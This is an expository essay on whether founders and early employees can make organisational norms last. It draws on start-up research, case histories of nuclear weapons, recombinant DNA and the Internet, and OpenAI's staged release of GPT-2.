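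The researchers had no records of which employees left, so they looked at who remained. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years' service was about 4.6 points lower, after allowing for recent turnover. They concluded that long-serving employees were leaving, but called the analysis exploratory. Such departures could make a change in a founding norm hard to reverse, because these employees are the most likely to want the old practice back.

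Baron and colleagues could not tell when each blueprint had changed, so high turnover may have led firms to change their blueprints. They think this unlikely, partly because no interviewee mentioned changing the firm's principles to reduce turnover. Hannan and colleagues dealt with the problem better by counting only what happened after the interviews. They followed 154 firms until June 2001 and recorded 28 failures, including firms that closed, vanished or were sold in distress. Firms that had changed their blueprint were about three times as likely to fail in any given period, whether or not they had also hired an outside chief executive. Hiring an outside chief executive without changing the blueprint made no detectable difference to the failure rate.

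That last result is weaker than it looks, because only 18 firms had appointed an outsider and kept the blueprint. The published figures are compatible with a risk of failure for these firms anywhere from about a sixth of normal to nearly five times normal. Hannan and colleagues have good evidence that changing the blueprint raised the risk of failure, but much less evidence that changing the leader did not.

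Among the 42 firms that later sold shares to the public, those that changed their blueprint without bringing in an outside chief executive grew about 5% more slowly in market value each month, and those that changed it and brought one in grew about 3% more slowly. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the leader who made the original promises breaks them. The difference between the two groups is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it would mean that growth slows more when founders reverse their own norms than when an outsider does. The prospect of slower growth evidently did not stop many of these firms from changing their blueprints.

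### When a founder or first employee dies

Founders usually leave a firm for a reason, such as a failing product or a quarrel with investors, and that reason might have changed the firm's practices even if they had stayed. Some economists therefore study deaths at a young age, which come closer to removing people at random. They match each firm that had a death with a similar firm that did not, and compare how the two develop afterwards. This removes the effect of any trouble the two firms share, such as a recession in their industry.

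In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (2023), Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues applied this method to US census data. They compared about 25,000 start-ups that had each lost one first-year team member aged 60 or under with start-ups of the same age, industry and state whose teams were similar in size and average age. They defined a company's founders as the three best-paid people present at the start, and a sole proprietorship's founders as the owner and the two best-paid employees. They called everyone else who worked there in the first year an "early joiner".

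Losing an early joiner reduced both employment and revenue by about 6% over the following five years, and the firms had not caught up after ten. When the person who died had joined in the second year, the firm recovered within two or three years. A founder's death did more damage than an early joiner's, mainly because the firm often closed. Firms that had lost a founder were about 26% more likely than their twins to close within a year, compared with only 2% for firms that had lost an early joiner.

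These results support the idea that first staff matter as well as founders, but they may not be good news for anyone who hopes to leave lasting norms. Choi and colleagues attribute the losses to "organization capital", which includes a firm's norms, routines and unwritten knowledge, and argue that early staff carry it with them. If they are right, a firm needs these people to stay. A norm that had become part of the organisation should have survived the death of one employee.

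Choi and colleagues' opening example suggests that early contributions can also last after the contributor leaves. Marissa Mayer joined Google in 1999 as a junior programmer and soon led the design of its home page. She left in 2012, but Choi and colleagues think her legacy there persists. Her work had become part of a product that millions of people used. An early developer's choice may last longer in an interface than in her team's habits, as the history of the typewriter keyboard would also suggest.

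Choi and colleagues observed jobs, revenue and survival, and inferred why losing an early employee affected them. Another possible explanation is that the employee had a rare skill or good relations with important customers. The contrast with second-year recruits is striking, but those recruits may have joined larger teams in which each person mattered less. Choi and colleagues did find that early joiners mattered relatively more in small teams.

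Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, used premature deaths to test whether founders hold change back, and found that start-ups were less likely to change after a founder died. The reduction was about 50%, according to a Knowledge at Wharton interview with one of the two researchers. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* describes two kinds of change, a move into a different industry and a relocation. The 50% figure should therefore not be applied to everything a firm does, and neither change is much like a new rule about who may use a product.

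The effect was larger in recessions, when a firm may most need to change direction. Kim and Kim attribute this to founders' special ability to bring together the people and money a big change requires. The effect was smaller when the dead founder had long experience in the industry, which suggests that some of these founders had been defending the original plan. Tim Westergren, a co-founder of the music service Pandora, refused for years to abandon its radio-style format, although Spotify had shown that listeners preferred to choose their own songs. He wanted Pandora to help people discover little-known musicians.

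This finding suggests that after a founder leaves, a practice he or she began, such as an AI lab's original review committee, may survive for years either because staff believe in it or because nobody left has enough authority to abolish it. A founder who stays, like Paul in the earlier example, may be best placed to end a practice he or she began.

Kim and Kim's working paper *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* found that a founder's death also makes other employees more likely to leave, and that this effect is stronger in older and larger start-ups. This is hard to reconcile with the Stanford finding that a new chief executive made little difference to turnover after accounting for the blueprint. The results may differ because founders who give up the top job can stay at the firm in another post, whereas death removes them altogether. The Stanford sample was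 also much smaller.

Together, the two findings about founders' deaths show that firms become less likely to change course just as they lose more of the people who remember why they chose it. A release rule could easily remain in force after staff have forgotten its purpose. For instance, the remaining staff might go on vetting applicants for access without knowing which kinds of misuse worried the founders.

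### Replacing founders on purpose

Investors often remove founders because they think somebody else would do better. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that replacing a founder improved the performance of start-ups with venture capital. In a simple comparison, start-ups that had replaced a founder did worse, but firms in trouble are also the most likely to replace their founders. To estimate the effect of replacement itself, Ewens and Marx used changes in American state laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any particular start-up.

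The result is compatible with the damage that Choi and colleagues found after founders' deaths. Investors choose which founders to remove and can line up a successor, whereas deaths are often sudden and affect good and bad founders alike. Ewens and Marx's method also mainly measures the effect in borderline cases, where the supply of outside executives decided whether the founder was replaced. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* (Thompson and Chen, 2015) offers a reason for mixed results. It proposes that founders are replaced when their ability doesn't match the quality of the business, and that replacement is most likely at the worst and the best firms. Thompson and Chen examined this account with data on 4,172 Danish start-ups and found that replacement was not clearly associated with better performance.

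Performance is a poor measure of a founder's influence on norms. Suppose investors replace a cautious founder with an executive who releases products faster, and sales double. Ewens and Marx's method would record an improvement, even though the firm had abandoned the slow releases the founder wanted. Evidence that replacement helps firms also gives owners a reason to replace founders, so founders may not always be there to defend their norms.

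In *Adaptation or Persistence?*, Alexy and colleagues (2021) studied how new ventures designed and redesigned their organisations. They found that founders' abstract ideas about organising tended to persist while specific structures changed. For example, a founder might continue to believe in small independent teams but redraw the teams several times as the firm grew.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the Stanford project's, since a blueprint such as "hire for cultural fit" is already fairly abstract and many firms changed theirs. Wording may explain some of the difference. A more abstract principle is compatible with more arrangements, so it is harder to show that anyone has abandoned it. "AI should benefit everyone" could justify publishing a model's weights, keeping the model behind an API or not releasing it at all. If a lab has kept that principle through all three policies, we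 can infer very little about deployment from the principle's persistence. To test whether a principle still guides a lab, outsiders would need to know beforehand which decisions it rules out.

### From start-ups to AI labs

None of these researchers measured deployment norms, and most of the firms they studied were far smaller than a leading AI lab. Choi and colleagues' data cover more than 6 million start-ups and about 72 million first-year team members, or roughly 12 per firm. The median firm in the Stanford turnover study had about 40 employees at the start of a typical year. In groups of that size, a founder can know everyone and personally correct people who break a norm.

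As an organisation grows, a smaller share of its staff will have learnt a norm at first hand, though Kim and Kim's finding about staff retention shows that size does not always reduce a founder's importance. Baron and colleagues calculate that with annual turnover of 13%, their sample's average, 57% of an original group of employees would remain after four years. With turnover of 26%, slightly under 30% would. If a lab also grew from 100 people to 1,000 over those four years, its original staff would make up less than 6% of the total even with 13% turnover. Everybody else would have learnt the lab's norms second-hand, as most participants did in the later generations of MacNeil and Sherif's experiment.

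The laboratory experiments may be better evidence of which norms fade than of how fast they fade. Weick and Gilfillan's players dropped rules that were troublesome to follow, and MacNeil and Sherif's groups drifted back towards what they would have chosen without prompting. At an AI lab, practices that cost money or delay launches would therefore be at greater risk than practices that customers and staff find convenient. Researchers could test this prediction with a full count of a lab's first-year practices that also recorded how much money and time each one took to maintain.

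AI labs also face pressures that the experiments left out. The groups estimating how far a light moved never found out that they were wrong, and they had no competitors. AI developers see what their competitors release and hear about harm that their own models cause. Competition could weaken a cautious norm much faster than anything in the experiments did, while a serious accident could revive one that had almost disappeared.

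A founder or early employee who resigns can recruit former colleagues and start a competing lab, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. A norm they upheld may then survive at the new lab while it weakens at the old one, which also gains a competitor that knows its methods. This possibility matters a good deal in the AI industry, but studies that compare firms with and without an early death cannot capture it.

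## Case histories of nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and the Internet

Case histories can trace a norm for decades, through the dismissals, rivalries and changes of government that comparisons of matched start-ups leave out. The builders of nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and the Internet all tried to set rules for what they had made, and they left good records. Four questions help compare the three cases: who controlled the money and materials, how easily others could replace the pioneers, who had legal authority, and which early choices survived.

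### The atomic scientists and the first bombs

Nuclear secrecy began in early 1939, when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission because he feared a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had recently discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and showed that each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Szilard then proposed that authors still submit their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that editors hold back the dangerous ones. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out in *We've Been Here Before* that this scheme was also voluntary and that nobody could enforce it.

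Some physicists did comply, with mixed results. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits Szilard with persuading Enrico Fermi to withhold his measurements of graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. But Soviet physicists published accurate graphite figures and the Germans apparently missed them, so Fermi's silence may have made no difference. Meanwhile, the Leningrad physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, he took this as confirmation that a bomb was a serious possibility and pressed Soviet officials harder.

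Governments took over once the work needed their money. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it fully committed and $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about one American in a thousand. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, strictly limited what each scientist could know, making the secrecy Szilard had requested compulsory. President Roosevelt reserved policy questions for a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the most insightful thinking about the bomb came from the scientists.

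Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory offered their views anyway. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. The scientists argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust countries needed to agree on controlling nuclear weapons. Even if no agreement was possible, they thought a demonstration was better because an attack would start the arms race early, and the United States would gain by delaying the race until it had a larger stockpile. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

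Other pioneers disagreed with them. A government panel of four scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, reluctantly concluded that a harmless demonstration could not persuade Japan to surrender. Edward Teller, who had helped Szilard campaign for secrecy, suggested in July that using a bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and so make nuclear peace more likely. The atomic scientists had no single norm to impose, and officials could find distinguished scientists who supported either course.

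That month Szilard and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) warned that the first country to use atomic bombs might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation". Truman never saw it. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it. The Nuclear Museum describes a slower route through the physicist Arthur Compton and the Army officer Kenneth Nichols to Groves, who held it until August, when an assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret.

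Gene Dannen, who published the petition with notes, found two later lists of its signers in the same archive file. The lists classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. Even if they did not, somebody was considering which signers the project could do without. By July 1945 the bombs were almost ready, and the signers' work no longer gave them much bargaining power.

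Individuals had mattered far more at the start. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working on the British project, flew to America in 1941 to ask why nobody had answered a British report on how to build a bomb. The head of the American committee had filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and their lobbying led to the full-scale American effort. Ord lists some fifteen people who may have changed the course of the project, although he warns that such a list favours people whose actions turned out to have large effects. The scientists on his list were much better at starting or speeding up work on the bomb than at restraining it. Niels Bohr, the most eminent of those who tried to restrain it, reportedly persuaded Roosevelt in 1944 that the secret should be shared with the Soviet Union, but Winston Churchill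 rejected the plan.

Officials also controlled what the public could learn about these objections. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they required eight changes before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the Franck Report in 1946. Franck and his colleagues originally wrote that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". A censor replaced the reference to tacticians with "considerations, merely, of military tactics", so the sentence no longer objected to who was making the decision, only to how it was being made.

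### Civilian control

The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In late 1945 the Army backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large say over nuclear research. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts how scientists led the argument that the bill gave the military too much power. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists among their supporters the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November.

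Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. According to the Department of Energy, Groves thought it too weak on security and objected to transferring control to civilians. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, and it moved authority from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. This was the scientists' clearest victory. They controlled no money or uranium, and they needed Congress and many allies to win it.

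The American Physical Society's account of the campaign concludes that the physicists "shaped the next half-century of science in government". That is fair with respect to the form of control. McMahon's first draft had also supported the spread of scientific information, which many of the scientists wanted at least as much, but Congress tightened the secrecy provisions after news of Soviet spying broke in February 1946. Aidinoff and Kaiser stress that the final law made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified until an official released them, and that the new commission kept many wartime procedures.

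The FBI and a congressional committee soon began to investigate members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had campaigned for the law, and spread allegations that they had Communist sympathies. Officials often cited national security when they refused to show the evidence to the accused scientists' lawyers. Szilard had asked for secrecy in 1939 to keep a weapon from Hitler. The secrecy continued after Hitler was dead and Szilard had lost influence over it, and officials now used it to silence scientists who wanted a say in nuclear policy.

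### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The 1946 law gave the new commission a panel of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. After the Soviet test of 1949, the commission asked them whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful than existing bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed the effort, although the members thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight present wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Fermi and I. I. Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought it very likely that America could detect a test by anyone who broke it. All eight believed that if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, America's existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

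The advisers had no power to decide. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* shows that the Atomic Energy Commission conceded it could not finally resolve the question either. Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Other scientists, Teller above all, were eager to do the work, so the advisers could not have stopped it by refusing to take part. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Oppenheimer later testified that the new design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue against it on technical grounds. His committee had objected mainly on moral grounds in 1949, but technical doubts had evidently added to its opposition.

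The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. The charges against him included old Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing the next spring, the commissioners voted four to one in June 1954 to revoke the clearance, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The US energy secretary vacated that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Oppenheimer's influence had depended on access to secrets, and the government could withdraw that access whenever it chose, despite his reputation as the father of the atomic bomb.

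### Advisers who kept their place

Many other scientists advised the government throughout the Cold War. In *Strange Stability*, the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson argues that these advisers served the arms race, contrary to the usual view that they were independent experts who restrained it. He summarises his case in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). The advisers' central idea was "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would gain by striking first because both could still retaliate. Wilson found that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had the theory, and that they later bent the theory to support policies they favoured for other reasons. Many advisers had ties to weapons contractors, and Wilson says that they always argued for more research and development.

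*Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a reader's essay on Wilson's book, retells its account of Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who became famous for opposing a missile defence system in *Scientific American* in 1968. According to Wilson, their first draft supported the system, and the magazine's editors steered them towards opposition. Both men also had contracts with weapons makers. Wilson calls the wider pattern "development without deployment". Advisers could oppose deploying a weapon, sometimes effectively, as long as the laboratories kept receiving money to design the next one.

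If Wilson is right, holding an advisory position is weak evidence of influence, because the advisers who keep their positions may be those who have stopped asking for anything that the people they advise would refuse. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability*, the advisers had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race. That incentive doesn't prove that they argued in bad faith or were wrong about missile defence.

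The 1949 report is hard to square with Wilson's "always". Oppenheimer's committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, not just deploying it. Yet in the same report the committee asked for more production of bomb material, faster work on battlefield nuclear weapons and a new project to produce neutrons. It also advised the commission not to reject projects merely because they were expensive. The committee was willing to give up one weapon, but its advice posed little threat to the weapons laboratories.

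### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learnt to join genes from different organisms and insert them into bacteria, which then copied them. The work needed only benchtop equipment, so any good university laboratory could do it, and many of these were in the middle of cities. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues began to worry that someone might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes that cause cancer. They published a letter in three leading journals asking biologists to suspend certain experiments until they understood the risks. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by Aidinoff and Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, reports "considerable buy-in" for the request.

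Berg asked for more than Szilard had, since he wanted a halt to the research itself, but his circumstances were more favorable. There was no war, the pause was temporary, and biologists could get on with other experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also funded much of the field, so American biologists had reason to expect that official rules would follow.

In February 1975, Berg's group met at Asilomar in California with colleagues, almost all of them life scientists. They recommended extending the pause for the time being and matching the precautions for each experiment to its risk. The guidelines the NIH published in June 1976 drew heavily on these recommendations, banning some experiments and setting four levels of physical containment for the rest.

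| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted entry, warning signs, and cabinets for work that might release droplets |
| P3 | Controlled entry, and air pressure that draws air into the laboratory |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, showers, sealed cabinets and treatment of all air and waste |

Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria. For one grade of these, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could sometimes choose between stricter laboratory containment and more thoroughly tested bacteria. To copy DNA from most primate tissues, for instance, they could use this grade in a P4 laboratory, or work in a P3 laboratory with a grade whose weakness other scientists had confirmed in tests on animals and people.

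On the evening the NIH announced the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on the work at Harvard and MIT. The city set up a review board of citizens, physicians and scientists and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn. In February 1977, the city council unanimously adopted an ordinance that added site inspections and a city biohazards committee to the federal requirements. Residents of several other university towns also debated the scientists' recommendations rather than simply accepting them. Still, Cambridge mostly added supervision to the scheme from Asilomar and kept its central idea, that precautions should increase with risk.

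The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but it had no such power over companies that took no NIH money. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of the technique, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Over the next two years, Congress considered several bills that would have given the guidelines the force of law, but many biologists lobbied against them and none passed. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, and in 1980 the NIH set up a way for them to submit their plans without exposing trade secrets. The companies had their own reasons to comply, since an accident could have led to lawsuits or a harsh new law.

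The guidelines also affected technical choices. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, because copying the human insulin gene in bacteria required P4 containment. Genentech and its academic partners instead made the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less, and in September they announced that they had produced human insulin.

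The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed only modest precautions and no advance federal approval. Supporters pointed to safety tests, including one in which bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus proved much less infectious than the virus itself. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial and international competition did more than the evidence to loosen the rules. These explanations are hard to separate, because competition gave people a motive to look for reassuring evidence, and the evidence they found was in fact reassuring. The biologists had at least made a decision that was easy to correct, as Collingridge would have advised.

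The NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA turned to reviewing human gene therapy in the 1980s. It lost its power to approve trials in 1997, and in 2019 the NIH ended its review of individual trials, saying that other regulators already did the same work. The containment levels lasted longer than the committee's powers. Laboratories around the world now use four biosafety levels, and some AI labs have modeled their own safety levels on them.

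### The end-to-end principle

The Internet's designers had a lasting influence on it through its architecture. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a network should generally just carry data and leave other work to the computers at either end. Its main example is a file sent from one computer to another. The data might become corrupted on the first computer's disk, in a device along the way or in the second computer's memory. Even a perfect network would prevent only some of these errors, so the receiving computer still has to check the whole file. Further checks inside the network are then worth having only if they save time.

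"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case in which programmers had trusted the network's own checks. The network tested data for errors on each link, but not inside the machines that connected the links. One of these machines was faulty and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time this corrupted the source code of an operating system, and its owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printed listings.

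The principle also produced a deployment norm. If the network can carry data without interpreting it, people can launch a new service without asking its operators for permission, as Tim Berners-Lee did with the World Wide Web. Anyone could offer any service without having to test it first, which was almost the opposite of the biologists' norm.

Engineers and companies later departed from the principle without anyone formally abolishing it. The original design gave each computer an address of 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. When these began to run short in the 1990s, engineers introduced network address translation. A household or office uses one public address, and its router records which machine inside started each conversation so that it can forward the replies. An outside computer normally cannot start a conversation, because the router has no record of which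 machine should receive its message. Engineers published the method in 1994 as a short-term measure. Its permanent replacement, a system with addresses of 128 binary digits, has existed since the 1990s, but much of the Internet still relies on translation because each network can get by without switching.

Firewalls, which block unwanted traffic, also put decisions inside the network. Messages sent through a large social network usually go through a company's servers, and the company can inspect, delay or refuse them unless they are encrypted. In *Rethinking the Design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark (2001) attributed the pressure on the principle to distrust between users, the commercial interests of service providers, government demands and an influx of less expert users. Clark had co-written the original paper and was now explaining why the norm he helped establish no longer suited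 everyone.

The platforms have helped restore part of the norm. Google engineers designed QUIC, a transport protocol that encrypts most of its control information to prevent devices inside the network from interfering. They had to build it on top of an older protocol because many firewalls and network address translators discard traffic they do not recognise. These devices depart from the Internet's original design, but they have become almost as hard to change as the design itself.

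### Jon Postel and the root servers

Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had kept the Internet's lists of names and numbers since the network's early days. He worked under US government research contracts, but his authority rested largely on trust. When someone types a web address, their computer may need to consult a root server, which directs it to the right part of the naming system. In 1998, twelve of the thirteen root servers copied their master list from the other one, which was run by Network Solutions, a government contractor.

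On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed the operators of eight other servers and asked them to copy the list from a machine he controlled, and they did. Users noticed nothing because the two lists were identical, but Postel had shown that he could take over the top of the naming system with one message. The White House adviser Ira Magaziner told him to undo the change. Postel called the change a test and reversed it within days.

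The test shows that Postel still had considerable personal authority almost thirty years after the network began, since the operators had no legal duty to obey him. It also shows that this authority gave him little power against a government that objected. On 30 January the US Commerce Department published a proposal to move these functions to a new private body. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, was founded that September, with Postel as its intended chief technical officer. He died in October, aged 55.

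The single, coordinated root remained in place after Postel's death. ICANN took over his work under an agreement with the Commerce Department, which kept a right of oversight until 2016. Everyone gains from using the same list of names, so the practice needed no founder to defend it. Postel's informal management was more fragile and ended once names became commercially valuable.

### Status in the Internet's standards body

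The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops most of the Internet's technical standards. It has no formal membership, and anyone may take part. In 1992 its senior architecture board, which included several pioneers, proposed basing a new address system on a rival family of standards. Ordinary participants revolted, and the open process the founders had set up allowed these newcomers to overrule them. A reorganisation moved the power to approve standards from the board to another committee.

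Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), in *Status, Quality, and Attention*, measured how much a well-known name helped a proposal at the IETF. The IETF announced new proposals by email, and for a time it shortened the list of authors to "et al." when unusually many proposals arrived. This hid some prominent names for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. By comparing proposals with visible and hidden names, they estimated that the names themselves could explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between high-status and other authors. Proposals from high-status authors also attracted more discussion.

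The effect disappeared for proposals that had passed an initial screening and received closer scrutiny. Reputation seems to have helped people get their proposals considered more than it helped them get approval after a careful reading. High status also doesn't imply early involvement, since many senior participants joined long after the founders. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe linked a slowdown in the IETF's work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts created by commercialisation. Both studies concern which standards the IETF publishes, but companies can ignore a published standard, as the slow spread of the new addresses shows.

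### What three cases can support

| Question | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled money and materials? | The government, almost completely | The NIH at first, then increasingly companies; the materials were easy to obtain | The US government at first, then many companies and users |
| Could others replace the pioneers? | Yes, once the main discoveries were made | Yes, many laboratories could do the work | Yes, although Postel had unusual personal authority |
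| Who had legal authority? | The president, Congress and a commission | The NIH over its grants, and some cities; no general federal law | Unclear until 1998, then ICANN under US oversight |
| Which early choices survived? | Secrecy and civilian control | Matching precautions to risk | Open standards and a single root; the end-to-end principle in part |

Aidinoff and Kaiser claim that scientists and technologists never held "unilateral sway" over how the technologies they studied would be assessed, deployed or governed. The Internet is a fair test of this claim because it was not one of their cases. Their third case was forensic technology, chiefly the polygraph. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, used his version to investigate a real theft in 1921, and the press renamed it the "lie detector" against his wishes. Larson did not decide where it would be banned or where it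 would spread. Courts mostly refused its results as evidence, but employers adopted it, and by 1983 Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million tests a year.

The claim that early developers did not have "unilateral sway" holds for the Internet as well, but biologists and Internet engineers came close to having it for long periods. Between July 1974 and June 1976, biologists largely decided among themselves which recombinant DNA experiments to allow. The Internet's engineers had even more freedom for most of two decades, when the government funded their work and seldom interfered. "Unilateral sway" is also easy to refute, because a group can have a great deal of influence without being the only one that does.

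Aidinoff and Kaiser's stronger claim is that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. They credit Cambridge's ordinance with helping to create the trust that let its biotechnology industry thrive. The ordinance may have helped, but a city with both Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the industry anyway, and they do not compare Cambridge with a similar city that adopted only the NIH guidelines.

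Three cases cannot establish a general rule about pioneers, particularly when they are well documented because the pioneers organised, protested and kept their papers. Such histories seldom include inventors who never tried to influence how their work was used, or who controlled it so quietly that nobody objected. Three cases are also too few to separate the sixteen possible combinations of answers to even four yes-or-no questions. A single case can still refute a universal claim. The biosafety levels show that an early norm can work without its founders holding office, and Oppenheimer's fall shows that founding a technology does not guarantee a say in its use.

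Unlike most of these pioneers, many founders of AI labs run the company that owns the models, and some control its shares. Oppenheimer and Berg depended on money that a government could withdraw, and Postel had no company or law behind him. Boyer's position at Genentech is a closer parallel, and the scientists' rules applied there only because the company agreed to follow them.

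## How release practices and technical designs spread from the first labs

Until 2019, AI researchers generally expected one another to publish a new model's code and weights online with the paper describing it. Possible harm to outsiders played no part in this custom. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane traces OpenAI's efforts to change the custom, the earliest he knows of. He interviewed 42 people in the field between 2019 and 2021, while the new practices were still taking shape, so his account relies less on hindsight than most histories of a norm. However, he studied the research field as a whole and had limited access to what went on inside OpenAI.

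### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, often convincingly. The model came in four sizes, and OpenAI published only the smallest on 14 February, the day of the announcement. It withheld the larger models, the training data and some of the code because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. In May it named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing the larger versions gradually and watching how people used each one before releasing the next.

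A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described how the decision came about. Staff had been trying the model out for months, and some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American elections of November 2018. Cameron realised how good the model had become while he was in an airport, using it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. Staff also wanted to set an example, because they expected far more dangerous models within about five years and thought the field should practise caution before it needed to. They were in a hurry because a Google blog post in January had listed realistic long articles as an exciting use of a similar model.

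OpenAI's staff were trying to establish a norm with GPT-2, which makes it an unusually direct test of how far early developers can shape norms. Other researchers soon began building similar models.

| 2019 | OpenAI publishes | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | |
| May | 345 million | The Grover team publishes code and smaller models, and sends its largest to researchers who ask |
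| June | | Connor Leahy announces a copy of the largest GPT-2, then decides not to publish it |
| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | Two students at Brown University publish a copy of the largest GPT-2 |
| September | | Salesforce publishes a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Grover team publishes its largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

Many academics disliked the plan. Some saw GPT-2 as a small step in ordinary research and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, especially because journalists had tried the model before other scientists could. Others thought somebody would copy it within a month or two whatever OpenAI did. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that researchers needed the large models to build defences. His team trained a model to write fake news, then adapted it to detect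 machine-written fake news.

OpenAI shared the larger models with outside researchers, but its six-month report named only four partner groups. Zellers' team and the Brown students built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted. OpenAI's tight limits on research access encouraged the copying it was trying to delay.

Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2, using computing power from Google that he valued at $43,000. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, told him more about possible misuse, but this moved him only a little. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then granted that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but said that labs would one day need to be able to delay a release without pressure from their peers. Leahy changed his mind at once, because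 he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm.

Commercial competition worked against the norm. Google gave free computing power to Leahy, the Brown students and others. One of the students told Shevlane that Google wanted published work to show how easily its chips could train large models, since anyone who built on that work would then have to rent the chips. The chip maker NVIDIA responded by publishing code for training a model more than five times the size of GPT-2, but did not release the weights.

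Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open-source AI, said it would not publish a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also waited, out of respect for its colleagues, though it said they exaggerated the danger. These companies observed the norm without fully sharing the belief behind it. Google and Microsoft quietly withheld models too, but the evidence here is weaker. Shevlane could not interview the people who built those models, and his account of Microsoft's and NVIDIA's motives comes largely from Cameron, who had an interest in believing that OpenAI's example had worked.

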